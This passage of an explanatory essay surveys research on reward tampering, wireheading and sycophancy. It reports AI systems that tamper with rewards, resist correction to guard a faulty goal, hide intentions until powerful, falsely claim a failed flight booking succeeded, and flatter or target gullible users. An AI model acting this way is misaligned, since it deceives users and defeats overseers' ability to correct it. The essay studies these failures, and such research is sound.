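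Lenoir and colleagues' result may depend partly on the test. The review *Sugar addiction* reports that, by other measures, rats seem less motivated to get sugar than to get cocaine or heroin. Saccharin is also a poor stand-in for the things that matter in life because it is a substitute, like the sucralose in Yudkowsky and Soares's analogy. The rats may simply have preferred one artificial pleasure to another. Lenoir and colleagues suspect that such intense sweetness can override self-control and lead to addiction.

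Company is a better comparison. In 2018 Marco Venniro, Yavin Shaham and colleagues gave rats a choice between a drug and time with another rat. *The impact of social variables in preclinical models of cocaine abuse* explains that the rats first lived in pairs, then one of each pair learned to work for access to its partner. *What does a dollar mean to you?* reports that in a 2021 experiment with cocaine, every rat chose company every time unless the researchers considerably delayed the meeting or punished the rat for choosing it. The review *Dopamine Circuit Mechanisms of Addiction-Like Behaviors* adds that pleasant company can protect even rats with long experience of cocaine or heroin. In another laboratory's test, described in *Differential Effects of Accumbens Core vs. Shell Lesions*, rats first learned to prefer a place where they received cocaine. After only four 15-minute meetings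 with another rat in a different place, they preferred that place instead.

These experiments make it less likely that any strong reward will crowd out everything else. They are less reassuring about a superintelligence, which could offer the drug immediately while friends remained as slow and awkward as they are now. It might also copy what makes company rewarding. In *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse*, researchers found the neurons that became active when rats met young rats, and the rats then worked to have those neurons stimulated directly. Nobody seems to have tested whether a rat would choose that stimulation over a real companion.

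### People who see it coming

Knowing that a strong reward exists evidently doesn't force a person to pursue it. Unlike rats, people can protect themselves by learning what heroin does before they take it, and most who know decline it. They can accept that it feels good and still judge the offer by what they want now, such as keeping their job and looking after their children, and they can see that the drug would weaken those wants. Even most people who try heroin don't become addicted. Robinson and Berridge put the share who do at 25 to 40 per cent.

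But foresight helps only if people know what they are being offered and can refuse it. The woman with the thalamic electrode had accepted it for her pain, and many Parkinson's patients take their drugs so that they can move. The craving was a side effect of a treatment they had good reason to want. A superintelligence could likewise cause craving through a treatment or a form of entertainment whose effects its users hadn't foreseen. It could also give people the stimulation without asking, and then their earlier objections would protect them only if the machine took those objections into account.

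### Bliss and craving are different failures

A machine could replace what people value with real and lasting bliss. A hedonist would welcome that, and most other people would consider it a loss, though one for which the bliss was a large compensation. Or a machine could leave people craving something they hardly enjoy. Even a hedonist has to reject this, because it brings little pleasure. It might satisfy a crude desire theory that counts every urge as a preference, but not one that gives weight to the woman's pleas for someone to take the stimulator away.

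Current evidence better supports the idea that craving, rather than pleasure, could override what people want. Researchers have produced craving in rats without any sign of pleasure, and doctors have accidentally produced it in patients using ordinary drugs. The German patient's ratings and reports from others suggest that electrical stimulation can produce bliss, but these episodes lasted minutes or days. Nobody has shown that a person can stay in such a state for years, or that doing so would displace their other values.

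Craving is also easier than pleasure to mistake for success. Suppose a person presses a button 20 times an hour for an electrode that gives strong pleasure, but 1,000 times an hour for one that gives almost none. A machine that judged preferences by behaviour would choose the second electrode for everyone. A similar mistake is possible with AI systems, and researchers have begun to measure liking and wanting separately in the people who use them.

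A superintelligence that aimed at pleasure itself might avoid the mistake of producing craving instead. It could find the brain's hedonic hotspots and keep them active, and their small size and fragility might be a problem only for human surgeons. Permanent bliss therefore remains possible, but it would probably require a machine that understood pleasure well and pursued it deliberately, while a machine could produce craving just by giving people more of whatever they reached for.

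## Whether a machine trained on reward pursues the reward itself

A machine that pursued only its own reward signal would not serve anyone's preferences, and it would give people pleasure only while doing so raised the signal.

Mathematical work shows fairly clearly that a machine defined as maximising the reward it receives will tamper with that reward if given the chance. Researchers disagree about whether training on reward produces such a machine.

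### Agents that can rewrite their observations

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent change its observations before they reach it. Their idealised agents weigh every possible future by its probability and take the action with the highest expected value, which no real computer could do.

One of them, a reinforcement-learning agent, observes a reward between 0 and 1 at every step, so it sets the box to show 1 permanently. It doesn't have to be sure that the box works. Ring and Orseau assume the worst case for using the box, in which, if there is no box, trying to use it earns nothing and ordinary work would have earned the full reward. Even then, the agent will use the box once it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1/(2 − r), where r is the average reward it would otherwise get. If ordinary work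 earns 0.5, the threshold is about 67 per cent. If it earns 0.9, the threshold is about 91 per cent, because a successful agent has less to gain.

Two agents without a reward signal also use the box. One has a goal that certain observations would satisfy, so it shows itself those observations. The other is built to predict its next observation correctly, so it uses the box to make its observations predictable. Only an agent built to seek knowledge avoids relying on the box, since it learns nothing from observations it has written itself.

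Ring and Orseau compare the reinforcement-learning agent to a drug user who can still think clearly and see the world, since the agent has to falsify only its reward. They then let the environment change the agent's program. In a simplified case, the agent's best strategy is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to survive, because it gets full reward as long as its program stays intact. A wireheaded machine that plans ahead would therefore keep acting, contrary to the hope that it would just stop, and it would attend to people when they might switch it off or keep it running.

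### True reward and observed reward

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, use four symbols to describe the problem:

- s is the state of the world, including the machine's own sensors.
- u(s) is the true utility of that state, meaning how good it is by the standard the machine is supposed to serve.
- d is the "self-delusion function", which represents whatever the machine has done to its reward signal.
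- r = d(u(s)) is the reward the machine observes.

If the machine has left its signal alone, d changes nothing and r equals u(s). If it has fixed the signal at 1, r is 1 whatever u(s) is. Everitt and Hutter give the example of a machine that gets 1 for winning a chess game and −1 for losing. Suppose it can win 60 per cent of its games.

| What the machine does | Average true utility | Average observed reward |
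| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaves the signal alone and plays to win | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Fixes the signal at 1 and plays to win | 0.2 | 1 |
| Fixes the signal at 1 and loses every game | −1 | 1 |

A machine that maximises r will fix the signal at its maximum. Since r then no longer depends on the chessboard, the machine has no preference between winning and losing. If u(s) measured how well people's lives were going, the machine would be just as indifferent to how they went, except where people could affect the signal.

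Everitt and Hutter compare this to Nozick's experience machine. An agent that maximises observed reward would plug in, while one that maximises u(s) directly would refuse, because a delusion doesn't improve the state of the world. But engineers would then have to write u(s) down, and they don't know how to do that for a goal such as making humans happy.

Letting the machine learn u(s) from its rewards doesn't solve the problem by itself. Suppose the chess machine assigns a probability of two-thirds to losing being worth −1 and one-third to losing being worth +1, while a neutral position is worth 0 either way. Losing then has an expected value of −1/3, so the machine should prefer the neutral position. But if it sets its reward signal to 1 and then loses, the reward will seem to prove that losing is worth +1. A simple learner judges losing by what it will believe after receiving that reward,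 so it chooses to lose. Everitt and Hutter warn that machines that learn preferences by watching people can also bias the evidence towards a goal that is easier to satisfy.

They propose to allow an action only if the rewards the machine expects to see afterward match those it would expect from its present beliefs about u(s). Fixing the signal at 1 and losing breaks this rule, because the machine would be certain of seeing a 1 although it believes that losing probably deserves −1. The machine can still learn from rewards it has not tampered with. In their analogy, someone can find out whether there is milk in a fridge by looking inside, but not if he holds a picture of milk in front of his eyes.

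In a small simulation with 20 states, an ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state that falsely inflated its reward. The rule kept the second agent from doing this, and under most settings left it only states that didn't distort the reward. Everitt and Hutter call the result a tentative starting point. Their proof covers only a single action followed by a single reward. The designer also has to supply initial beliefs about u(s) that agree with the machine's predictions, and nobody knows how to do that reliably.

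### Judging plans by present goals

Another remedy is for the machine to score every future it predicts with its current reward function. That function gives a low score to a future in which a new function awards the machine maximum reward for doing nothing. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on machines that can rewrite their own programs. Hibbard gives a human version in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, judging possible outcomes by what he cares about now, such as his health and relationships. People who decline heroin because of their jobs and children reason the same way.

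Everitt and colleagues work out the consequences in an extended version of their diamond world. The designers want diamonds, but the machine starts with a faulty reward function that rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. A user in the grid corrects the function if the machine passes by, and the machine can also alter its own function. Suppose the grid contains one diamond and two rocks, and the machine can move all three to the goal area.

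| How the machine plans | What it does | Final reward it observes | Reward the designers intended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximises whatever reward it will receive | Makes rocks and diamonds both count as +1 and collects everything | 3 | −1 |
| Uses its present function and foresees that a new one would change its behaviour | Avoids the user and collects rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Uses its present function and plans as if that function would never change | Lets the user correct it and collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |
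| Tries to learn the function the designers intended | Goes to the user first and collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |

The main limit of judging plans by present goals is that a machine may protect a faulty goal from correction. The machine that avoids the user does this, and although it does not try to inflate its reward, in this example it does more harm than the machine that tampers. A superintelligence with a badly stated goal, such as producing smiles, could likewise resist its builders because a correction would mean fewer smiles.

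A machine that plans as if its reward function will never change has no reason to resist correction, but it also has no reason to seek it. This machine does well only because its route happens to take it past the user, who corrects it. A machine that tries to learn the intended reward function does seek correction, but it relies on its designers' account of how a user's feedback relates to what the user wants. If that account is wrong, the machine may dismiss good corrections as uninformative. Everitt and colleagues add that it might learn more by forcefully interrogating the user.

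The remedy also depends on assumptions about the machine's surroundings. If other people or machines can read its reward function, it may change the function to convince them that it will cooperate. Using the present function also doesn't help if the machine can falsify the information the function receives. To prevent this, the machine's goal has to concern the state of the world as the machine models it, and the model has to be accurate. Hibbard accepts this requirement but thinks a machine with an inaccurate model will have simpler problems than wireheading. His example is a man who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair.

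### Why a capable machine might turn to tampering

These remedies assume that engineers can choose how a machine evaluates its plans. But developers today mostly train a network until it behaves well, without writing in its goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that a capable machine trained this way could come to favour tampering even if it never had the chance to tamper during training.

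A machine trained on reward can be compared to a bear cub that does tricks for fish. The cub grows into a grizzly, realises it can take the fish from its trainer's hands, and loses interest in the tricks. Every success in the machine's training ended with a high number in a computer's memory. A simple system may only learn that doing what people ask leads to reward. A system that understands its own training could notice that the number explains all its past successes equally well, and that controlling the number would give it full reward at all times, even when it can't do what people ask.

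Standard reinforcement-learning theory assumes that the agent cannot affect its reward mechanism. But when a general-purpose machine acts in the real world, the computer that stores its rewards is part of the world it can affect. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne that, under what they regard as mild assumptions, the policy with the highest long-term reward then tampers with that mechanism. Since people would try to stop the tampering, the machine would also have a reason to hide its intentions until it had enough power to keep receiving the reward.

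If the machine aims to receive as much reward as possible, this reasoning is hard to fault. But the training record alone doesn't establish that aim. A record of a thousand requests, each satisfied and then rewarded, is consistent both with a machine that wants reward and with one that wants to do what people ask. Bengio and colleagues call tampering the uniquely rational solution for an agent "that takes reward maximization seriously", but a machine trained on reward might not be such an agent.

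### Reward as a cause of habits

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, denies that a machine trained on reward usually pursues the reward itself. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. He argues that reinforcement learning doesn't normally produce agents like this, because the training method responds to a reward by making the decisions that led to it more likely in similar situations. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", which doesn't suggest a treat.

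He imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the computations active at those moments, which deal with recognising rubbish, picking it up and finding the bin. Later, the robot learns what the button does and considers pressing it. Doing so would strengthen the habit of pressing the button, and the robot would no longer tidy up. A robot that wants the rubbish in the bin would therefore leave the button alone, because it judges the plan by its present goals, even though nobody designed it to.

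One objection is that training selects for high reward, so it must select for agents that want reward. Turner answers that training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot is rewarded only when it reaches a goal that is also the only red object in sight, training favours reaching red objects as strongly as it favours getting reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for leaving descendants without making that their overriding aim.

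Another objection is based on theorems showing that certain learning methods eventually find the policy with the most reward. Turner replies that these theorems require the learner to explore far more than any real agent would. If they applied to people, anyone who would find cocaine extremely rewarding would eventually travel across the world to get it.

Turner allows exceptions. If a machine already chose actions because it expected reward, training would strengthen that way of choosing, and he thinks intelligent agents will probably care about reward to some small extent. He also suspects that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. A note added in 2023 limits the essay to methods that adjust a network's behaviour directly from reward. An agent that works out the future reward of each plan and picks the highest is built to optimise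 reward, and Turner's argument gives no reason to expect restraint from it.

Turner therefore disagrees with Bengio and colleagues mainly about what a machine uses to compare its plans once training has made it capable. Bengio and colleagues assume that it uses the reward it expects to receive, while Turner assumes that it uses goals it picked up earlier, when it was thinking about rubbish or another task. More intelligence doesn't settle the disagreement, because it would make either kind of machine better at pursuing what it already pursues.

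Turner's account is weaker for language models than for his robot. He originally argued that a system wouldn't have thoughts about reward early in training, so training couldn't strengthen them, but language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. In a later essay, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, he withdraws that argument and says he now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously. A reader replied that reward-seeking seemed quite plausible, and that people may avoid drugs mainly because drugs are a bad way to get reward over a lifetime. A machine that directly controlled its reward signal would not have that reason to avoid triggering it.

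Even if Turner is right, a machine might still interfere with its reward. His colleague Quintin Pope says in a note to the first essay that the robot would probably want to control the button so that no one could use it to change the robot's values. So a machine that seizes its reward mechanism may be protecting some other goal, good or bad.

### Models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting tested what happens when a language model controls its own reward. They used two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The three tasks were classifying film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. An automatic measure scored the summaries by comparing them with reference summaries. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

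The models were trained under three conditions. In the first, the reward was an outside score for the answer. In the second, the model also graded its own answer on a scale from 0 to 1, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the third, that grade was the reward. The second and third conditions used the same prompts, so a difference between them should come from the model's control over its reward.

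When Llama's own grades set its reward, it soon gave its summaries close to full marks, while their outside score stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 when the reward came from outside. Across the experiment, grades for summaries exceeded the outside scores by about 0.92 when they counted as reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't, so more than half of the inflation was present even without the reward. Africa and Ting call this baseline overconfidence, though part of it may come from the scoring, since a good summary worded differently from the reference can get a low mark. For film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, the grades that counted as reward were only about 0.20 too high.

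The experiment shows that models can learn through ordinary training to exploit control over their reward when they have it from the start, but it doesn't show that they wanted reward. Suppose a model sometimes gives itself a grade of 0.4 and sometimes 0.9. Training strengthens the second response more, so after enough rounds the model nearly always gives itself a high grade. This can happen without the model thinking about reward, and Turner's account of habits predicts it as readily as the theory of Bengio and colleagues does.

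The poor summaries are not evidence of a sacrifice either. When the reward depended only on the grade, good answers received no more reward than bad ones, so the models had no incentive to improve. Mistral still got about 75 per cent of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat the task and the grade as two sources of reward, but doing the task well brought no reward in that condition. A simpler explanation is that Mistral could already do arithmetic and training didn't destroy the skill.

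To find out whether a model had reward as a goal, researchers would have to put it in a new situation where it could get the reward or complete the task, but not both, and see which it chose. Africa and Ting didn't test this, but they found that separating the grade from the reward removed much of the inflation. They warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades anyway if it realised that people used them to decide whether to deploy it.

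### Trials with larger models

Anthropic trained versions of its model Claude on a series of tasks meant to lead it, step by step, towards altering its own reward function. Turner's later essay reports 8 alterations in 33,000 trials, or about one in 4,100, and takes this as evidence that such systems don't care about tampering. Bengio and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that advanced models are capable of weak forms of tampering. Both readings are compatible with the result, since the behaviour was possible but rare. We can't tell from the numbers why the model altered its reward function in those eight cases.

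If a model tried to find out how a test was scored, its motive would be hard to determine. It might be pursuing a high score for its own sake, or trying to learn what counts as completing the task.

Turner argues that when current models do what people call "reward hacking", they nearly always find an unintended way to pass a task without tampering with the reward signal. For example, a model that should write a working program writes one that only produces the answers its tests check for. One reader of his later essay thinks that models such as OpenAI's o3 do want to "solve the task", in a sense closer to what earns reward than to what people intended, and that stronger versions of this drive could be dangerous for much the same reasons as pure reward-seeking. If such a machine's task were to make Anna report that she was satisfied, it could succeed without tampering with its reward signal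 or giving her anything she wanted.

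## What systems trained on human approval do for the people who use them

Developers already train language models partly on whether people say they are satisfied, usually right after a short exchange, when a paid rater judges the answer or a user presses a thumbs-up button. Suppose Anna has shouted at her sister and asks a chatbot whether she was right. One answer tells her that she had every reason to be angry, and another suggests that she ring her sister and apologise. The first is more pleasant to read, but the second might do her more good, which she wouldn't find out until a week after she had pressed the button.

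Training can also turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. If 55 of 100 raters prefer the comforting answer, a model that only maximised its predicted rating would give that answer every time, including to people like the other 45. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the model's earlier behaviour, which weakens this effect. Under the standard formula, a model that began by giving the two answers equally often would end with odds of (55/45)^(1/β) in favour of the comforting one, where β is the weight of the penalty. If β is 0.1, the odds are about 7.4 to 1, so the model gives the comforting answer 88 per cent of the time.

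The result is usually called sycophancy, a tendency to please or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. It can arise without developers intending it or the model wanting approval, just as the models that graded themselves in Africa and Ting's experiment didn't have to want reward. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) note in *Who's in Charge?* that developers now often supplement human ratings with examples generated from written principles, though human feedback still plays a central part in training.

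### Training on the thumbs-up button

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests how bad the effect could get. The researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, talk to simulated users played by other language models. The simulated users gave each conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After every round, the researchers adjusted the model towards the answers users had liked and away from the ones they had disliked, repeating this until the ratings stopped rising.

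In one setting, the model had to book a flight, but its booking tool returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give a thumbs down when the model mentioned it. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to ask whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they felt tempted by drugs or violence and rated it well if it encouraged them. Within a few rounds, it learned to do so.

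The outcome so far was almost guaranteed, because the users rewarded bad answers. In the more worrying test, only 2 per cent of users were gullible people who rewarded encouragement, while the rest rewarded sound advice. The model learned to identify the gullible users from their descriptions, and encouraged them while giving everyone else sound advice. An inspector who read 50 random conversations would have a 36 per cent chance of seeing none with a gullible user. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect the change either, since the model scored about the same on them as before training.

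The remedies only partly worked. Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to three-quarters of the total. This barely reduced the harmful advice in the therapy setting but improved the model's scores on the standard tests, which could give a developer false confidence. They also had a second model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting this stopped the lies, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the second model was less able to recognise as a fault.

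Williams and colleagues wrote the simulated users' weaknesses themselves, and the largest model they tried, with 27 billion parameters, is small by today's standards. They point out that running the same experiment on real people would raise ethical problems. They showed that ordinary training will find and exploit a weakness in the ratings, even a rare one, but they couldn't determine from simulated users how many real people rate in such exploitable ways.

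### Advice that takes the user's side

Real people do seem to prefer a chatbot that agrees with them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how readily 11 models approve of what their users have done. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models took the writer's side in 51 per cent of these cases.

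They also gave the models 6,560 statements about doubtful conduct, such as putting a former supervisor's signature on a document. The models approved in 47 per cent of the answers that openly approved or disapproved, which numbered about 1,400 for the typical model. Open approval therefore appeared in roughly one in ten of all answers, and open disapproval slightly more often. The remaining answers were neutral or approved only by implication.

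Three experiments with 2,405 Americans tested the effects of such approval. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o for eight rounds. About half got a model told to treat their behaviour as justified, and the rest got one told to treat it as unjustified. The first group rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right than the second group did, and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise try to mend the relationship.

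A developer who looked only at the ratings would have kept the approving model. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that people rated its answers 9 per cent higher and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again for similar questions. They called it "objective" and "fair" about as often as the other group used those words for its own model.

The comparison is limited because one model was instructed to approve and the other to condemn, and no participants talked to an even-handed one. The gap could come from flattery making people stubborn, criticism making them contrite, or both. The conflicts were also ambiguous, so some participants who felt vindicated may have been right. In two further experiments, people imagined themselves in quarrels that Reddit readers had already judged against them. The effects were larger, with willingness to make amends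 falling by 28 and 21 per cent, but these participants had no real relationship at stake.

The answer also affects Anna's sister, who can't rate it. In the live experiment, the approving model's responses mentioned the other person less often and included less consideration of that person's point of view. So even if Anna truly wants comfort, a system that learns only from her ratings will tend to leave out the preferences of the people she talks about.

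People do object to obvious flattery. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after a public backlash from users who found the model "overly sycophantic", which shows that a developer can correct the fault, at least after the public complains. But Cheng and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, before that update, and it already sided with people whom Reddit readers had judged to be in the wrong. Going back to an earlier version removes the obvious flattery but may leave the milder kind that people describe as fair.

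### Four weeks with a friendly machine

All these ratings come from a single conversation, when a friendly manner is still new. The best evidence on what happens later comes from a trial reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). A third of the participants had used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year, mostly general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT.

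A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal calculations to push its answers in one direction. Kirk and colleagues used one to push Llama-3.1-70B towards what they call relationship-seeking, which meant that the model joked, expressed feelings, claimed experiences of its own and took a personal interest in the user. Adding the vector made the model warmer, and subtracting it made the model cold and formal. Doing each at half and full strength gave five versions, including the unaltered model. Written instructions can produce similar personalities, but users can argue a model out of those, and they had much less success when the personality came from the vector.

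Kirk and colleagues recruited 2,028 UK adults, matched to the population by age, gender and race, and randomly assigned each to one version. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half were randomly assigned to discuss their emotional lives, and the other half to debate UK policy. Half of all participants had a model that remembered earlier conversations. About 1,820 people completed the four weeks. A separate group of 1,506 people had one session and answered further questions a month later.

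After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Slightly more than half of the change came from people getting to like the cold versions, whose ratings rose by 0.19 points a session. The rest came from the novelty of the warm versions wearing off, as their ratings fell by 0.17 points a session. People did not find the warm versions more helpful at any stage.

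A developer choosing between the warm and cold versions on first impressions would therefore overestimate the appeal of warmth almost threefold. One who waited until the twentieth session would still have chosen the warm versions, because they remained ahead. If both trends had continued at the same pace, the cold versions would have caught up after about 12 more sessions, but the trial ended before then.

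Attachment moved the other way. Each week participants rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress. This rating was 6 points higher with the warm versions. It rose in every group over the month, by about 2 points a week on average, and somewhat faster with the warm versions. Over the same period, participants felt less and less understood by the AI. Those who had used a warm version also rated themselves about 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future. A single session had no such effect a month later.

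Robinson and Berridge distinguish wanting from liking in their work on addiction. Following them, Kirk and colleagues took separation distress as a sign of wanting, and ratings of how likeable and engaging the model was as a measure of liking. They sorted participants by whether each measure rose or fell over the month.

| Liking | Wanting | Share of participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rose | Rose | 45% |
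| Fell | Rose | 23% |
| Fell | Fell | 18% |
| Rose | Fell | 14% |

The 23 per cent who came to want the AI more while liking it less matter most here, because a system that counted their return visits as success would serve them badly. But the largest group came to like the AI more as they grew attached to it, as people do with new friends, and nothing in that pattern suggests that their attachment was bad for them.

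The percentages cover everyone in the month-long trial, including people with the coldest version. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one more person falls into the worrying group for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one. The rates are about 25 per cent with the warm versions and 21 per cent with the cold ones, so most people in that group who used a warm version would probably have shown the pattern anyway. Emotional conversation with a warm version, which is closer to what companion apps offer, added one such person for every 11 compared with policy debates with a cold version.

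Kirk and colleagues call the pattern a signal of "dependency formation", which is a strong phrase for an answer to one survey question. Sadness at the end of a week's conversations is much milder than the craving of the woman who wore an ulcer into her finger turning up her brain stimulator. The rise in sadness came mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the AI for good, and a late jump could cause someone with no earlier trend to be classified as wanting the AI more. The sorting also ignores the size of changes, so a tiny fall in liking counts as much as a steep one.

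At the end, participants could finish at once or stay, for no extra pay, to say goodbye to their AI. This choice gave a measure that didn't depend on what people said about their feelings. Forty-four per cent stayed. The odds of staying were about twice as high as in the one-session group, though people weren't randomly assigned to the two groups. Warmth made less difference than one might expect, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. Some of them felt worse for doing so.

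### Whether a month of company did people any good

Before and after the month, participants filled in standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general well-being. Warm versions made no measurable difference compared with cold ones. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a margin of error from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, and even the top of that range would be a very small average benefit. People felt slightly better straight after talking to a warm version, by 2.5 points out of 100, but this effect shrank over the month.

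People who spent a month discussing their emotional lives with an AI ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy with it, by 0.06 standard deviations. This gap may reflect a benefit from debating policy rather than harm from discussing feelings. Compared with people who had used the AI only once, those who discussed their feelings for a month were no worse off, while the policy debaters were a little better off. This explanation deserves little weight, though, because the comparison with the one-session group wasn't randomized and the published figures for the debaters' gain are inconsistent (an estimate of 0.09 inside a range from 0.08 to 0.25).

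The trial also didn't randomly assign anyone to a month without AI. We can therefore conclude from it that warmth added nothing to a chatbot's effect on health, but not whether talking to a chatbot is better than talking to nobody. Kirk and colleagues cite other studies that report less loneliness among users of AI companions and, in some cases, fewer suicidal thoughts. Their conclusions exclude systems built for therapy, which other researchers have tested separately. Their participants came from the general population, and 93 per cent agreed that they had enjoyed taking part. Someone with no one else to talk to might benefit more from a warm chatbot than these participants did, or become more dependent on it.

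People were most engaged by the model, and most attached to it, when its warmth was set to half strength. They liked it less at full strength. This counts against the idea that developers will keep adding charm until users can't leave, since a system that learned from ratings would stop near the peak. But Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found them getting steadily warmer. The typical 2025 model scored about 0.28 on the steering vector's scale, not far below the half-strength version that created the most attachment.

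The model was also more sycophantic at warmer settings. In separate tests, its sycophancy scores rose from 37 per cent at the coldest setting to 89 per cent at the warmest, over a slightly wider range of settings than the trial used. Some of what participants first enjoyed and later tired of may therefore have been the model's agreement with them rather than its friendliness, and the trial cannot separate the two.

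### What people rate well in ordinary use

Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude during one week of December 2025. They looked for exchanges that could lead people to believe false things, make moral judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. In one group of conversations, people had Claude manage their love lives. It wrote each message word for word, including the emojis, and gave instructions such as "wait 3-4 hours". People sent what it wrote and came back for the next message.

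Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI might seriously distort someone's picture of reality, made up 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. A service with 100 million daily conversations would still have about 76,000 such cases a day. A figure for all conversations also hides differences between topics. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but less than 1 per cent of those on software.

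Anthropic's own models classified the cases. Their ratings were within one level of human judgement more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale has only four levels, which makes that agreement less impressive. Most of the cases are also potential rather than actual harms. For example, a person who asks for a script may know exactly what she wants to say but be bad at saying it.

Sharma and colleagues also studied a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs up more often than average in every subject area. The thumbs-up rate was far below average when there were signs that users had sent the AI's messages and regretted it, such as writing "it wasn't me". But it was still above average when there were signs that users had come to believe something false because of the AI.

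The button therefore recorded only the mistakes that users noticed, not the ones that fooled them. For example, a person who has just accepted that her colleagues are spying on her is likely to be grateful to the chatbot that confirmed it. If developers trained on her rating, they would reward the chatbot for confirming her belief.

Users who want firm answers might just be more generous raters, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested the next step, from ratings to training. They wrote 360 requests that invited the AI to take over a person's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and had a preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, pick the best. Its choices were about as disempowering as answers picked at random. If it had simply learned users' tastes, it should have picked the more disempowering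 answers more often. The preference model offered no protection, but the result is mildly reassuring because the fault that Williams and colleagues produced in small models evidently doesn't follow from every use of human preferences.

### From chatbots to a superintelligence

The models in these studies are all far weaker than a superintelligence would be, and greater ability could help or harm users. A more capable machine would be better at predicting that Anna will wish she had rung her sister, but also at finding the words that make her press the button today. Nothing in these studies suggests that ability alone would favour the prediction over the persuasion. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, the model used its improved understanding of users to identify the ones it could exploit.

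The decline in liking may be the finding least likely to apply to a superintelligence. Participants in the trial were getting used to a machine whose warmth stayed the same for a month. A superintelligence could detect when each person's interest was fading and adjust its manner for that person. If it succeeded, people might go on enjoying its company for years. That would be closer to the lasting pleasure hedonists hope for than to a craving for something people no longer like, though it would still be a poor result for anyone who wanted real friends.

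AI systems flatter their users partly for commercial reasons, which have little to do with how intelligent the systems are. User ratings cost a developer nothing and pleased users come back, and Cheng and colleagues argue that companies therefore have little incentive to make their systems less flattering. Social media companies had the same incentive to please users, even though their software was much simpler. A superintelligence built by a company that depended on its popularity could also flatter its users, even if the technical problem of giving a machine the right goal had been solved. If its builders didn't depend on its popularity, it might not have this fault at all.

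Developers can also measure this fault, unlike most dangers in this subject. They can ask users again after a month and count how often a model sides with people who are in the wrong. To correct it, they can reduce the model's warmth, as Kirk and colleagues did with a single vector. Any correction requires someone to decide what the system should aim for instead of immediate approval. Laukkonen and colleagues warn that a system meant to help people flourish can become paternalistic if its makers' values are hidden inside it. They would let users choose, for example, a system that follows instructions or one authorised to hold them to their long-term goals.

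Collecting ratings later would catch regrets like those of the people who sent messages they hadn't written. It would also make training harder, because a rating given after a month covers some twenty conversations and doesn't identify which answer helped. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, four weeks with a warm version made people see their AI as more of a friend and want more AI companionship, so users' wishes would already have changed by the time they gave the later rating.

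## Which preferences count when the system can change them

A month with a chatbot may change people's wishes only a little, but a superintelligence could change them a lot. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, points out that a system can become very good at satisfying wants it helped create. People's choices are then no longer independent evidence of what benefits them.

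Permanent bliss is the extreme case because making someone blissful may also make them approve of being blissful. Suppose Anna gives each of two possible lives a score out of ten. In one she keeps her projects, and in the other a machine treats her brain so that she is always blissful. The treatment also changes how she scores both lives.

| Who gives the rating | Life of projects | Life of bliss |
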